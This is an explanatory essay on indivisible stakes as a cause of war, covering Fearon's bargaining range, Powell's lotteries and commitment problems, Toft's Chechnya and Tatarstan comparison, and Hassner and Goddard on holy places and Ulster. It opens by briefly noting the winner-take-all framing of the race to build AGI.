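# Indivisible Stakes as a Cause of War and the Winner-Take-All View of the AGI Race

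## What is an indivisible stake, and how could it cause war?

An indivisible stake is a disputed thing that the parties can allocate in only a few ways, typically by giving all of it to one side or the other. A throne is the standard example, since two claimants cannot both be king of the same country. Scholars of international relations study such stakes as a possible cause of war because they may leave diplomats no compromise to find. Some people make a similar claim about the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at or above human level. They call the race "winner-take-all" because they think whoever builds AGI first will gain nearly everything at stake and the others will lose it.

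The modern discussion starts with political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (*International Organization*, 1995). Fearon accepts that leaders are sometimes irrational, and that they sometimes enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer its harms. He sets both explanations aside and asks why rational leaders who weigh those harms, and who act for their state as a whole, would ever fight.

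### The inefficiency puzzle and the bargaining range

However a war ends, both sides would have been better off reaching the same result without fighting. This is true even for a victor who thinks the gains justified the losses, since the victor would have preferred the same gains with fewer losses. Both sides also know before the war that fighting will bring them losses. The inefficiency puzzle is the question of why they don't agree in advance to a settlement that avoids those losses.

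Familiar explanations of war tend not to explain why a state would choose it over a less destructive way of settling a dispute. Writers often point out, correctly, that no world government exists to stop states from using force, but this does not give a state a reason to prefer force to a settlement. Other writers assumed that some disputes are deadlocked, with no available deal that both sides prefer to war. Fearon used a small model to show that such deadlocks arise much less easily than it might seem.

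Suppose states A and B dispute an issue, such as control of a territory, that they can settle at any point from 0 to 1. The number is the share that A controls, so 1 gives A everything and 0 gives B everything. If they fight, A wins with probability p and the winner takes the whole territory. War has a cost of cA for A and cB for B. Both costs are greater than zero, and each is measured relative to how much that state values the territory. A state that cares little about the territory therefore has high costs in this sense even if it expects few casualties.

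On average, war is then worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B. A prefers any share above p − cA to fighting. B gets the rest, so B prefers peace as long as A's share is below p + cB. Both sides therefore prefer any settlement between p − cA and p + cB to war, and this set of settlements is the bargaining range. Its width is cA + cB, the combined cost of the war, so the range exists as long as war costs something.

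In Fearon's illustration, two players can share 100 dollars if they agree on a split. Either can instead go to war, which costs each of them 20 dollars and gives each an even chance at the whole sum. War is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 dollars to each player, and both do better under any split that gives player A between 30 and 70 dollars. If A's chance of winning rose to 70 percent, the range would move up to between 50 and 90 dollars, but it would still be 40 dollars wide. A stronger player would therefore get a better split, but the difference in strength wouldn't by itself give either player a reason to fight.

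The result depends on three assumptions. First, both sides understand that there is some true probability of A winning, even if their own estimates differ. Second, neither side likes to gamble over the stakes, so each likes a sure half at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing (Fearon allows that Hitler may have been an exception). Third, the parties can divide the issue as finely as they wish. An indivisible stake violates the third assumption.

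### When the parties cannot split the prize

If the 100 dollars must go entirely to one side, with the odds still even and fighting still costing each side 20, there are only two peaceful settlements. In either one, the side that gets 0 would rather fight, because fighting would get it 30 on average. The bargaining range still runs from 30 to 70, but no available settlement lies inside it. The two sides therefore fight even if both are perfectly rational, agree about the odds and dislike war.

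Higher costs make the problem go away. If war cost each side 60, it would be worth 50 − 60 = −10, and a side that expected to lose 10 by fighting would rather walk away with nothing. The threshold in this example is 50. In general, one side will give up the whole prize peacefully if its cost of war exceeds its chance of winning multiplied by the value of the prize. One such side is enough. (If both are in that position, each would still like the other to be the one that yields, so they have something left to quarrel about, but neither wants the war.)

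Students often learn a shorter rule, that war results if the stake is indivisible and worth more than the bargaining range. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Applications*, a set of lecture slides from 2023, gives this version. The rule works for the running example, where the range is 40 wide and the prize is worth 100, but it fails when the odds are lopsided. If A has only a 10 percent chance of winning, war is worth 10 − 20 = −10 to A, so A will let B have everything and there is no war, even though the prize is still indivisible and worth 100.

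In Fearon's more careful statement, war over an indivisible issue takes "small costs for fighting and bad luck". The bad luck is that none of the few possible settlements falls in the range that both sides prefer to war. Suppose the prize is two islands, neither of which can be split. If they are worth 65 and 35, each side can take one, because both values lie between 30 and 70. If they are worth 80 and 20, the side left with the island worth 20 would rather fight. Both disputes allow exactly four settlements, but only the second leads to war. So to tell whether an indivisible stake could cause war, one also has to know how much its pieces are worth compared with what war would cost.

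### Private information and commitment problems

Fearon considered three mechanisms logically sound. He found indivisibility the least compelling of them and devoted most of the article to the other two.

Private information, which is what one side knows about its own strength or resolve and the other does not, can hide the bargaining range. If both players in the example are certain of victory, each values war at 80, and no split of 100 gives both of them 80. Neither can trust what the other says about its strength or resolve, because each has a reason to bluff to get a better deal. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost sure they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at even. Japan had no good way to correct the Russians, because they had no reason to believe a boast and explaining the war plan would have spoiled it.

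A commitment problem arises when both sides prefer a settlement to war, but the settlement fails because at least one of them would later gain by breaking it. Fearon's main example is preventive war, which a state starts now because it expects to be weaker later. The rising state would willingly promise to stay moderate once it is strong, but nobody can hold it to that promise. On this account, the declining state fears a future attack less than the poor peace terms it will have to accept.

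A commitment problem can also look like an indivisible stake. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more. Fearon argues that the two governments could have divided what they were fighting over if the Finns had been able to trust Stalin to stop at the islands, even though it might seem indivisible from outside. Robert Powell, another political scientist, later extended this reasoning to indivisible stakes in general.

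The mechanisms can also work together. Suppose that whoever attacks first in the running example wins 60 percent of the time. Each side now needs at least 60 − 20 = 40 to keep the peace, so only settlements that give each side between 40 and 60 will hold. The parties could safely share the islands worth 65 and 35 before, but 35 is now too little for either side to accept. Fearon thought first-strike advantages matter mostly because they narrow this range, which makes any difficulty in dividing the issue more dangerous.

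### Why Fearon doubted that indivisibility matters in practice

His first objection is that most international issues have many dimensions and allow many possible settlements. A dispute over who owns a port may also be about customs revenue, naval access and the rights of the people who live there, and the side that does not get the port can gain on the other issues.

Even when a prize cannot be divided, the side that yields it can be compensated with a side payment, which is money, goods or a concession on another issue. If A takes the prize, worth 100, and pays B 40, A ends up with 60 and B with 40, both more than the 30 each could expect from war. Any payment between 30 and 70 leaves both sides better off than war, so side payments restore the whole original bargaining range. When the compensation is a concession in another dispute, scholars call it linkage, and the arithmetic is the same.

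States have made such deals. Before the age of nationalism, princes often bought, sold and partitioned land. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Fearon notes that military threats in the US Senate apparently made Napoleon more eager to sell Louisiana. This fits his model, since a price agreed under such threats partly reflects what each side could expect from fighting.

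The parties could also take turns, or draw lots. If A and B toss a coin for the prize, each has the same even chance that war would give, and neither loses the 20 it would lose by fighting. The toss is therefore worth 50 to each of them, against 30 for war. This is a costless lottery, and Powell later proved in general terms that it is better than fighting. Fearon's example comes from the sociologist Diego Gambetta's research on the Sicilian Mafia, whose dons apparently avoided damaging internal wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families. The example is relevant to states because Mafia families also have no court to enforce their agreements. But construction contracts keep coming, so a family that loses one draw has a reason to accept the result and wait for the next. That reason is weaker when the prize is a throne, which may not fall vacant again for decades.

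Most scholars have followed Fearon on this point. *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025) surveys how scholars came to see war as a failure of bargaining. It still lists indivisible issues among the three causes, but notes that rationalists often doubt any issue is truly indivisible when side payments are possible. Game Theory 101's teaching page *Issue Indivisibility* treats indivisibility as an explanation of war "in theory but not in practice".

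### What makes an issue "effectively indivisible"

These remedies all exist in principle, but Fearon concedes that states often find them difficult or impossible to use. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 grew out of a dispute over whether Leopold, a prince of the Prussian royal house of Hohenzollern, should take the vacant throne of Spain. Fearon remarks that it "doubtless occurred to no one" to let two candidates alternate year by year. Alternating was physically possible, but it would have violated so many conventions that no government could have made it work at home.

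This well-known example is weaker than it seems. Leopold's family withdrew his candidacy a week before France declared war. France then had what it wanted on the throne, but it was demanding a guarantee that Prussia's king would never support the candidacy again. That demand looks more like a commitment problem than a quarrel over an indivisible crown. Fearon himself says the example of a throne is not wholly convincing.

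Cuba in 1898 is a clearer case of politics blocking a sale. President McKinley explored buying the island from Spain to avoid a war over it. In *Mr. Woodford to the President* (1898), Stewart L. Woodford, the American minister in Madrid, reported that a well-known Spanish merchant had told him Spain would never sell because "no Spanish Government could do this and live". Two days later the merchant admitted that he personally thought it wiser to sell than to fight and certainly be beaten. When Woodford suggested that Spain's ministers and businessmen might all privately prefer to sell, each afraid to let the others know, the merchant shrugged. The war began the following month.

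One unnamed merchant is weak evidence of what a cabinet was thinking, but the obstacle he described can be added to the running example. Suppose A keeps the prize and pays B, but B's government suffers a political penalty at home for selling that it would not suffer for losing a war. A will pay at most 70, and B needs at least 30 plus the penalty. If the penalty exceeds 40, the combined cost of the war, no payment satisfies both sides and the stake is again all or nothing.

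This also helps explain why Fearon lists three mechanisms but writes on the next page that there are "really only two ways to do it", and why his abstract mentions only private information and commitment problems. His article is about states that act as single, rational players. If a leader's own subjects make a throne or an island impossible to share, the cause lies inside the state. Fearon says at the outset that he will not cover such causes, though he calls them very important empirically.

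Fearon's broader evidence for the role of domestic politics is historical. Rulers in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries could divide and trade territory in ways that later leaders could not, and he contrasts the Congress of Vienna, which redrew Europe's borders in 1814 and 1815, with the negotiations after the First World War. Nationalism had made it more politically damaging at home for a leader to give land away, though the land itself was no harder to divide. Many of the issues that states fight over may well be what Fearon calls "effectively indivisible", but he attributes this to domestic politics and similar pressures, and only rarely to the thing in dispute.

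## Is indivisibility a separate cause of war or a problem of enforcing agreements?

Fearon mentioned lotteries as one practical way around an indivisible stake. Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), used them to argue that indivisibility is not a separate cause of war. Even if nobody can divide the prize, there is always some agreement that both sides prefer to fighting, and they fight because nobody can hold them to it.

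Powell took up indivisibility because private information explains some wars badly. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, and fighters usually know each other's strength and resolve well before then. In 1939 Britain became more willing to fight as it learned more about Hitler's aims, which is odd if uncertainty was preventing a deal. Powell thought indivisibility was the wrong explanation for such cases, although it seemed promising because an indivisible stake could in theory cause war even between states that know everything about each other.

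### The costless lottery

A war over an indivisible prize is a kind of lottery that does heavy damage to both sides. A coin toss offers them the same odds without the damage, so in the running example it is worth 50 to each side, while war is worth only 30.

The argument doesn't depend on these numbers. Let pA and pB be the chances that A and B end up with the prize if they fight. Let dA be the share of its value that the fighting destroys if A wins, and dB the share it destroys if B wins. If the intact prize is worth 1, war is worth pA(1 − dA) to A and pB(1 − dB) to B. A draw with the same odds is worth pA to A and pB to B, so both sides gain from it whenever fighting destroys something. If one side is stronger, they can weight the draw in its favour.

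The two sides do have to agree on the odds. If each is certain of victory, no draw can give both of them the chance they expect from war. But the argument holds even for leaders who like to gamble, a case that Fearon had ruled out by assumption. A leader who enjoys risk might turn down every safe compromise, but should still prefer a free gamble to an expensive one with the same odds. (Powell credits Fearon with pointing this out to him in correspondence.)

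Powell compares the draw to arbitration. Two parties to a contract dispute will both prefer an arbitrator to a court if each has about the same chance of winning either way, because a trial costs more. This only works if the ruling is binding, since otherwise the loser can still go to court. Powell concludes that there are two rationalist explanations for war, private information and commitment problems, and that indivisibility belongs under the second.

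### Why the loser might fight anyway

Suppose the two sides toss the coin and A wins. B now has nothing, but going to war is still worth 30 to it, so it breaks the agreement. A could have predicted this before the toss.

An even split of a divisible prize would not need outside enforcement, because each side would hold 50 and could expect only 30 from fighting. *Peace and War in Territorial Disputes*, an economic analysis of why such disputes turn violent, gives two conditions for a peaceful settlement: it must be worth more to each state than war, and the states' promises not to attack must be credible. The even split meets both conditions, but the coin toss meets only the first, because the promise to respect the result is not credible.

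The loser would comply if war cost it more than 50, because fighting would leave it worse off than getting nothing. But a side with costs that high would have given up the whole prize without a toss. So high costs make the toss enforceable only when the two sides did not need it to avoid war, though it could still settle which of them yields.

Holding the prize could also protect the result of the toss if the prize makes the winner stronger, as a fortress or a throne that comes with an army would. The loser will give up once its chance of victory falls below 20 percent, because war is then worth less than 0.2 × 100 − 20 = 0. But the odds are still even between the toss and the handover, so the loser does better by attacking at once. A neutral party strong enough to keep both sides away from the prize could solve this by holding it during the toss. Outsiders could also punish a loser who breaks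 the agreement, but the penalty would have to exceed the 30 that the loser expects from war.

Compliance is even harder to secure in Powell's version of the model. He treats the cost of war as damage to the prize, whereas Fearon gives each side a fixed cost. For war to still be worth 30 to each side, fighting must destroy 40 percent of the prize, leaving each an even chance at the remaining 60. A loser who holds none of the prize therefore loses nothing by fighting, however much of the prize the war would destroy. It will accept the result only if war would also destroy something else it values, such as the lives of its soldiers.

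### Shifts in power and the cost of armed peace

Powell warned that "commitment problem" would be little more than a catch-all if promises broke down for a different reason in every war. He therefore looked for a common mechanism and found one in large, rapid shifts of power.

His condition for preventive war shows how it works. Suppose two states can divide an income of 100 a year however they like. War would permanently destroy a share d of it and give the rest to the winner. One state's chance of winning a war will soon rise by D. When both states value future income almost as much as present income, the declining state will attack now if D(1 − d) > d. The left side is what it loses by fighting later instead of now, and the right side is what war destroys.

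With d at 0.4, as in the running example, D has to be more than about 0.67. A rise in the rival's chance of winning from 20 to 90 percent is therefore large enough. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 80 percent of the 60 that survives the war, or 48 a year. If it waits, the rival can expect 54 a year from war and will insist on at least that much in any deal, which leaves the declining state with at most 46. The rival could offer it the entire income for the first year, but for a patient state, one good year would not make up for the smaller share in later years. If the odds start out even, no shift is large enough, because the rival's chance can rise by only 50 points. If war destroyed only a fifth of the income, a rise of more than 25 points would be enough.

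The same inequality applies to first-strike advantages if D is the difference between a state's chance of winning when it attacks first and its chance when its rival does. In one version of Powell's model, the inequality also applies to territory that makes its holder stronger, such as a mountain pass.

Shifting power does not explain why the coin toss fails. The loser is just as strong as before, and it breaks the agreement because it now has nothing. Powell has shown that a promise fails in both cases, but not that it fails for the same reason, as he wanted a useful theory of commitment problems to do. *Stall Wars* (Spaniel, Bils and Judd 2020) describes another deal that breaks down while the balance of power stays the same. In its model, a weak and impatient side fights even if it expects to lose, because it can keep much of the disputed good until the war ends. The Tamil Tigers ran their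 own state in Sri Lanka in this way for more than two decades before their defeat. Both sides would gain if the weaker one kept its share for as long as the war would have lasted and then handed it over, but when the time came it would fight instead. *Stall Wars* distinguishes this problem from Powell's shifting power and links it closely to indivisibility.

Powell also describes how states can go to war because keeping the peace costs too much. Suppose two equally strong states each receive 50 of the 100 a year but have to maintain armies to deter each other. War would again destroy 40 percent of the income, but the winner would get the remaining 60 and no longer need to arm. Each state has an even chance of winning, so fighting is worth 30 a year to each. If each has to spend more than 20 a year on defence, peace leaves it with less than 30, and both prefer war even though neither is gaining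 power or misinformed. President Eisenhower raised a similar worry in 1953, when he wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might "drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship.

Powell counts this as a commitment problem too. Both states would save money by disarming if they could trust each other to do it. Slantchev's lecture notes *Causes of War* (2005), from the year before Powell's article, list the costs of peace and indivisibility as separate mechanisms. The number of causes depends partly on how broadly one uses the word "commitment".

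### Toft's theory of ethnic war

In *Indivisible Territory and Ethnic War* (2001), political scientist Monica Duffy Toft asks why some ethnic disputes become wars and others don't. She argues that war is likely when an ethnic minority demands independence for the territory it lives in and the state regards that territory as indivisible. If either condition is missing, the two sides can make a deal.

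Toft argues that an ethnic group's homeland is part of its identity. Control of the land lets the group protect its language, religion and culture, so its members may rationally risk their lives for a place with little economic value. Whether they demand independence depends largely on where they live. A group that forms the majority in one region can organise and fight there, and it can appeal to majority rule as well as to its history. Groups scattered across a country have neither advantage. Groups that live mainly in cities may have money and good connections, but they are often recent arrivals with weaker ties to the land.

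The state refuses for a different reason. It fears that if it lets one region leave, others may demand the same, so it may fight to keep even a poor region that costs it money. Toft expects this fear mainly in states with three or more ethnic groups. Czechoslovakia could split peacefully because no other group was waiting to follow the Slovaks.

This half of the theory fits easily into Powell's framework. Suppose a region is worth 10 to the government, but letting it go would endanger other regions worth 90. The government could give up the region without risking the others if they could credibly promise not to follow. It treats the country as indivisible only because it cannot rely on such a promise. The homeland half is harder to fit into the framework, because a group that sees its land as part of itself may not want what the other side could offer for it, even with a perfect guarantee.

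This theory predates Powell's article, which appeared online in January 2006, so it is not a reply to him. Powell cites Toft's 2002–03 article on the theory and gives that article one sentence in a passage about scholars who take indivisibility seriously. His references do not include another article Toft published in 2006, which discussed indivisibility and time horizons as explanations of war.

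Toft had already answered the older objection that side payments make indivisibility irrelevant in practice. In 2001 she wrote that this only moves the question back a step, because one then has to explain why some groups accept compensation and others, such as the Algerians, North Vietnamese, Bengalis, Palestinians and Chechens, refuse it. Her reply to that objection is reasonable, but it does not answer Powell's argument, which requires only a lottery and someone to enforce it.

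### What Toft's data show

Toft tested the theory with Minorities at Risk, a dataset of 275 politically active groups that had suffered discrimination or mobilised to defend their interests. She used the highest level of rebellion each group reached between 1985 and 1998, on a scale from 0 (none) to 7 (protracted civil war).

Her first regression compared 207 groups by where they lived. Regional majorities averaged 2.78 on the scale. Regionally concentrated minorities averaged about 1.2, dispersed groups 0.7 and urban groups 0.3. Only 37 percent of the regional majorities had avoided rebellion, compared with 68 percent of the concentrated minorities, 80 percent of the dispersed groups and 93 percent of the urban ones.

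The second regression covered 237 cases and added other possible causes. Being a regional majority still raised the expected rebellion score by 1.8 points. Living in what the group saw as its homeland raised it by about 0.9, and groups that had lived in a place longer also rebelled more. These results fit the homeland half of the theory, although the model explains only 17 percent of the variation in rebellion.

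The evidence on precedent is much weaker. Toft measured it by whether the state contained three or more concentrated groups, and found a small, statistically insignificant effect. The test was weak because 91 percent of the groups in the dataset lived in such states. Toft also found somewhat less violence in resource-rich regions than in poor ones, which suggests that states were not fighting mainly for wealth. That result is only marginally significant, and it does not show that states were fighting over precedent.

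A larger problem is that neither regression measures indivisibility. Concentrated groups may rebel more because they value the land differently, or because they are better able to fight. Toft's (2012) review of later research, *Self-Determination, Secession, and Civil War*, confirms that regional concentration is one of the field's most robust predictors of separatist war. She gives three reasons: concentration makes political organisation easier, makes military operations easier, and marks out the territory to claim. The first two concern the ability to fight, so the finding is good evidence about where separatist wars happen but much weaker evidence that indivisibility causes them.

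### Tatarstan and the two Chechen wars

To examine the causes more closely, Toft compared two regions that sought more independence from Moscow after 1991. Tatars made up 48.5 percent of Tatarstan's population, and about two-thirds of all Tatars in Russia lived outside it. Tatarstan's leader bargained over taxes and oil and said he had never talked of independence. In February 1994 he signed a treaty with Moscow that let Tatarstan sell half of its oil.

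About 715,000 of Chechnya's just over one million people were Chechens. Their leader, Dzhokhar Dudayev, declared independence in 1991, and in August 1994 he offered to resign if Moscow and the rest of the world recognised that independence. Russian troops entered Chechnya that December. President Yeltsin later wrote that his security council had agreed unanimously that losing Chechnya would begin the collapse of Russia. Wealth is a poor explanation for the decision to send troops, since Chechnya produced less than one percent of Russia's industrial output and drained the federal budget.

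Toft's comparison shows that the fear of precedent cannot by itself explain why Moscow went to war in Chechnya but not in Tatarstan, because Moscow had the same fear about both. The two regions made different demands. Moscow could give the Tatars more autonomy without giving them a state, but Dudayev wanted independence, which Moscow would not give anyone.

But the two peoples also differed in how much reason they had to trust Moscow. In 1944 the Soviet government deported most Chechens from their homeland, and more than a quarter of the deportees died. Autonomy inside Russia would have depended on Moscow's goodwill, which Chechens had good reason to doubt. Their demand for independence may therefore reflect a commitment problem as well as an attachment to the land.

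The second war began in September 1999, three years after a peace accord had ended the first. Toft wrote in 2001 that Russia's best option was to grant Chechnya independence. She argued that the risk of setting a precedent had become relatively small, partly because Russia's brutality in Chechnya had deterred other regions. If she was right, the reason Chechnya had been indivisible in 1994 no longer applied, yet Russia kept fighting. Toft suggests that Russia's sense of betrayal after the 1996 accord was perhaps the greatest obstacle to letting Chechnya go.

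She also thought the two sides saw the conflict on different timescales. Moscow believed in 1994 that it was fighting its first Chechen war, while Chechens saw the latest phase of a three-hundred-year struggle. A long time horizon can make even a terrible war seem worthwhile. Suppose a group values its homeland at 1,000 instead of 100 because its members count what it will mean to their descendants. With an even chance of winning, they would give it up peacefully only if the harm from war exceeded 500, rather than 50.

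Spaniel and his co-authors disagree with the idea, which they attribute to Toft's 2006 article, that bargaining fails when both sides are patient. In their model, equally patient states never fight. But those states can divide what they are disputing, so the result is weak evidence about patience when the stake is an indivisible homeland. Powell's own condition for preventive war gives Toft some support, because the future loss outweighs a good year now only if states are patient.

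### What the disagreement is about

In the running example, war requires both an indivisible prize and the lack of an enforcer. If the two sides could split the prize, they could take 50 each without an enforcer. If they had an enforcer, they could toss a coin for the prize. Powell is right that indivisibility alone does not rule out an agreement. But the commitment problem in this example exists only because the prize is indivisible, so indivisibility still matters even if we call the cause a commitment problem. *Indivisibility, Fairness, Farsightedness and their Implications for Security*, a working paper on why peace agreements collapse, similarly suggests that commitments to a treaty may lack credibility because of indivisibilities in how the parties perceive their shares of power and income.

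Powell and Toft are also trying to explain different things. Powell asks whether rational states could have a settlement that both prefer to war, and his proof that they could is convincing if its assumptions hold. Toft asks why one dispute turns violent when another does not. The absence of a world government cannot explain that difference, because there was no world government to enforce the deal with Tatarstan either. A plausible explanation is that the cases differ in what each side refuses to divide.

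Sudan's civil wars suggest that the two causes can reinforce each other. The first war ended in 1972 with an agreement that gave the south autonomy, and Toft notes in her 2012 review that southern demands had stopped short of secession. The northern government later broke the agreement and war resumed. Southerners then no longer accepted a promise of autonomy and insisted on their own state. The next settlement included a referendum on independence, in which 99 percent of southerners voted to leave.

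One could distinguish the two accounts by offering the parties to such a dispute a fair lottery with a guarantor they both trusted. If enforcement is the only obstacle, as Powell argues, they should accept. They might still refuse if they thought it wrong to gamble with a homeland at all.

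## Why do some stakes come to be treated as indivisible?

Toft attributed refusals to divide land to a group's attachment to its homeland and a state's fear of setting a precedent. Two other political scientists, Ron Hassner and Stacie Goddard, look more closely at how a stake comes to seem indivisible. Hassner studies holy places and thinks they come to seem indivisible because of what believers take them to be. Goddard thinks politicians often make a stake seem indivisible by accident, through the arguments they use to win support.

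### Why believers will not divide a holy place

*To Halve and to Hold* (Hassner, 2003) argues that so many groups fight over holy places because these places, unlike other plots of land, are indivisible. Hassner calls a stake indivisible when it meets three conditions, which Kono sets out and then criticises in *Sacred Space Conflicts* (2017). The parties must believe that splitting the stake would reduce its value (integrity). They must be claiming the same thing, with the same boundaries. And they must believe that nothing else of equal value could replace it (nonfungibility).

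The integrity condition rules out splitting the stake, the nonfungibility condition rules out a side payment, and the boundaries condition rules out settling the dispute by mapping what each side wants. If one side wants a hill for its shrine and the other wants the spring at the bottom, they only seem to be fighting over the same land, and a careful map would satisfy both.

Holy places tend to meet all three conditions. Believers go there to commune with the divine, which they think is present at that spot and not elsewhere. Walls, gates and rules of entry mark where the site begins. According to Naama's review of Hassner's 2009 book *War on Sacred Grounds*, believers see any attempt to divide the site as sacrilege. Hassner illustrates this with the judgment of Solomon, in which two women claim the same baby and cutting it in half would leave neither with a child.

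For Hassner, whether a temple is indivisible depends on whether the parties believe it can be divided, not on whether someone could build a wall through it. He adds that indivisibility causes trouble only when more than one group needs to own the same place.

Hassner also wants to predict, before a dispute starts, which sites will cause trouble. He looks at how central a site is to the faith and how strictly the faithful control entry and behaviour there. A community will do more to defend a central site, and is more likely to take a stranger's presence as an insult at a strictly controlled one. His chapter *What Is Sacred Space?* has a photograph of a small provocation of this kind at a medicine wheel, a stone circle in Wyoming where Native American worshippers tie prayer offerings. A Christian visitor had put a Bible inside the circle. Hassner concludes that coexistence "is only possible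 where it matters the least", as at some minor folk shrines that rival groups share.

### Forced division and the Temple Mount

Governments have tried to divide holy places anyway, by putting up barriers, giving each group its own hours of prayer, or keeping one group out altogether. Hassner accepts that a strong third party can impose such an arrangement, but finds that it usually satisfies nobody and breaks down when one side thinks the balance of power has changed. This part of his account is close to Powell's, since a division imposed by force lasts only as long as there is enough force to maintain it.

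Other negotiators have treated a holy place as ordinary real estate. Hassner's example is the Camp David summit of July 2000, where the United States tried to broker a final peace between Israel and the Palestinians. One of the hardest issues was the compound in Jerusalem where the Al-Aqsa Mosque stands. Jews and Christians call it the Temple Mount, and Muslims call it the Noble Sanctuary. Hassner writes that Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, broke off a discussion because Madeleine Albright, the American secretary of state, called it the Temple Mount. The Palestinians took this as evidence that the mediators favoured Israel.

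Albright's choice of words probably did not cause the summit to fail, because the two sides also disagreed about borders and refugees. The episode is better evidence that the American team was poorly prepared, since it had come to settle who would own the site without agreeing on what to call it.

### What religious leaders can and cannot redefine

If the obstacle is a belief, the people with authority over that belief may be able to change it. Hassner therefore wants governments to involve religious leaders, and one of his two main successful examples is Mecca in 1979. Armed rebels had seized the Grand Mosque, which surrounds the Kaaba, the holiest site in Islam. Islamic law forbids fighting there, so the Saudi government could not simply send in troops. It turned to the country's senior clerics, who found legal grounds for using firearms there, and the army retook the mosque.

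The clerics changed what people could do at the site in an emergency without making it less holy. Hassner doubts that anyone could have made it less holy, because he thinks a place stays sacred permanently once believers have recognised a divine presence there. Leaders can sometimes draw worshippers elsewhere. Rome became an alternative to Jerusalem for Christian pilgrims when the Muslim conquest made the journey dangerous, and Muslim rulers built the Dome of the Rock in Jerusalem while a rival held Mecca. But this takes a charismatic leader who knows the religious law and a community willing to follow.

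The Mecca case is weak evidence about rival claims to a holy place, because the government and the rebels were not looking for a way to share the mosque, and the clerics were close allies of the ruling family. Hassner's other example of success, the arrangement for the Temple Mount after Israel captured it in 1967, is more relevant. Israeli commanders consulted both Muslim and Jewish clerics, but the rabbis could not agree among themselves. Hassner re-evaluates his conclusions in the 2025 edition of *War on Sacred Grounds*, which still includes both cases as successful compromises.

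Kono doubts that more clerics would help. A Muslim who believes that no Jewish temple ever stood on the site has no reason to concede anything to Israel there, and a religious leader may hold that belief more firmly than a diplomat. Kono also asks who decides which religious leaders count, and why they should settle a matter that endangers people of every faith and none. He would keep claims that rest only on faith out of the negotiations. That may be fairer, but it is hard to see how it would have helped at Camp David, where the delegates cared about the site largely because of such claims.

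### Goddard's chain from rhetoric to deadlock

Most territorial disputes are not over shrines. In *Uncommon Ground* (2006), Goddard argues that whether a territory appears indivisible depends on legitimation, the public reasons each side gives for its claim. Politicians choose those reasons to rally supporters at home or put pressure on an opponent, but the reasons appeal to some audiences and alienate others. When they appeal to people on the other side, they build ties between the two coalitions, and each can see some justice in the other's demands. Otherwise the ties break, each side comes to see the other's claim as illegitimate, and they enter negotiations with claims that cannot both be met.

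In this account, politicians usually want to win an argument, not start a war. Duck of Minerva's *Territoriality and Beyond* (2009) reproduces Goddard's own summary, which describes a "lock-in" effect in which politicians are later trapped by language they chose for short-term gain.

Goddard applies the theory to Ulster, the northern province of Ireland, during the struggle over Irish self-rule. The politics of 1885 and 1886 show how one step could lead to the next. Charles Parnell, who led the Irish nationalists in the British parliament, told a crowd in Cork that no man had the right to fix the boundary of a nation's march. This was a good way to unite his supporters behind Home Rule, an Irish parliament within the United Kingdom. The Conservative politician Lord Randolph Churchill wrote privately that if the Liberal leader William Gladstone took up Home Rule, "the Orange card would be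 the one to play". Orange was the colour of militant Ulster Protestantism, which Churchill wanted to use to beat Gladstone in London.

Both appeals worked on their intended audiences, but most Ulster Protestants cared little for talk of one Irish nation, and Irish Catholics were equally unmoved by calls to defend Protestants and the Union. Politicians who sought votes from both groups lost support. Ulster's Liberals had drawn Presbyterian and Catholic voters by campaigning for land reform, but they won no seats in the province in the 1885 election.

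After that, each side's principle ruled out the other's claim. Nationalists held that Ireland was one nation, so Ulster's Protestants were a minority within it and had no right to opt out, and unionists applied the same reasoning to the Irish within the United Kingdom. Fearon had observed that nationalism made land harder for leaders to trade, and Goddard's chain is one explanation of how that can happen.

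Her most ambitious claim, that none of this was inevitable, is also the hardest to prove. Politicians choose language that they expect to work, so the rhetoric of 1886 may have reflected a division that already existed. Ulster Protestants had religious and economic reasons to fear a parliament in Dublin whatever Parnell said in Cork. The deadlock was also incomplete. By 1914 the party leaders were negotiating over which counties to leave out of Home Rule. Those talks failed, largely over Fermanagh and Tyrone, but Britain partitioned the island in 1921.

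The later history is better evidence for Goddard, because the same territory became easier to compromise over. Ulster's indivisibility caused almost a century of conflict, she writes in *How Northern Ireland Became Divisible (and Why Jerusalem Has Not)*, a chapter of her later book. The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 then let people in Northern Ireland identify as British, Irish or both. It kept the region in the United Kingdom for as long as a majority there wished, so both unionists and nationalists could defend the agreement by appealing to consent. Elden's review of the book, *Thinking Territory Politically*, points out that leaving the decision to "the people" assumes that everyone accepts the border that determines who those people are, and some nationalists saw the border of 1921 as the original wrong.

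### Where Hassner and Goddard disagree

Goddard's explanation is constructivist, meaning it holds that people create a political fact through shared ideas and practices. She argues that indivisibility is a product of political interaction, not a property of the land or of individual minds. The politicians in her account are still as calculating as those in Fearon's, and they make territory indivisible while pursuing ordinary political advantage.

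Hassner only partly agrees with this view. He accepts that what matters is the belief rather than the stones, and that religious authorities can reshape the belief to some extent. But he thinks some constructivists make indivisibility sound too easy to undo. If politicians could create and dissolve it at will, nobody could predict which sites would cause conflict, yet he thinks a site's features make such predictions possible. Toft similarly argues that something people have made indivisible may be no easier to divide than a baby.

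The anthropologist Richard Sosis, in *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible*, suggests that the disagreement comes partly from treating shrines and countries as the same kind of thing. A shrine has a gate where somebody controls entry, while a holy land has vague borders and contains ordinary places such as rubbish dumps. Sosis interviewed religious Jews in northern Israel who believed that the holy people buried in the town of Meron protected it from terrorism. After a suicide bomber killed nine people at the Meron junction in 2002, they told him that the junction lay outside the town's historical borders. They kept the belief and moved the boundary, which would be much harder with a walled compound.

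Governments have sometimes given up territory they had called indivisible. From 1972, successive Israeli governments declared Gaza eternally united with Israel, but in 1993 Israel transferred its governance to the Palestine Liberation Organization, and in 2005 it removed its settlers. Jerusalem was divided from 1948 to 1967, which Goddard takes as evidence that the city is not naturally indivisible. But the dividing line left the whole Temple Mount on the Jordanian side, so this history supports Goddard's claim about the city without refuting Hassner's claim about the shrine.

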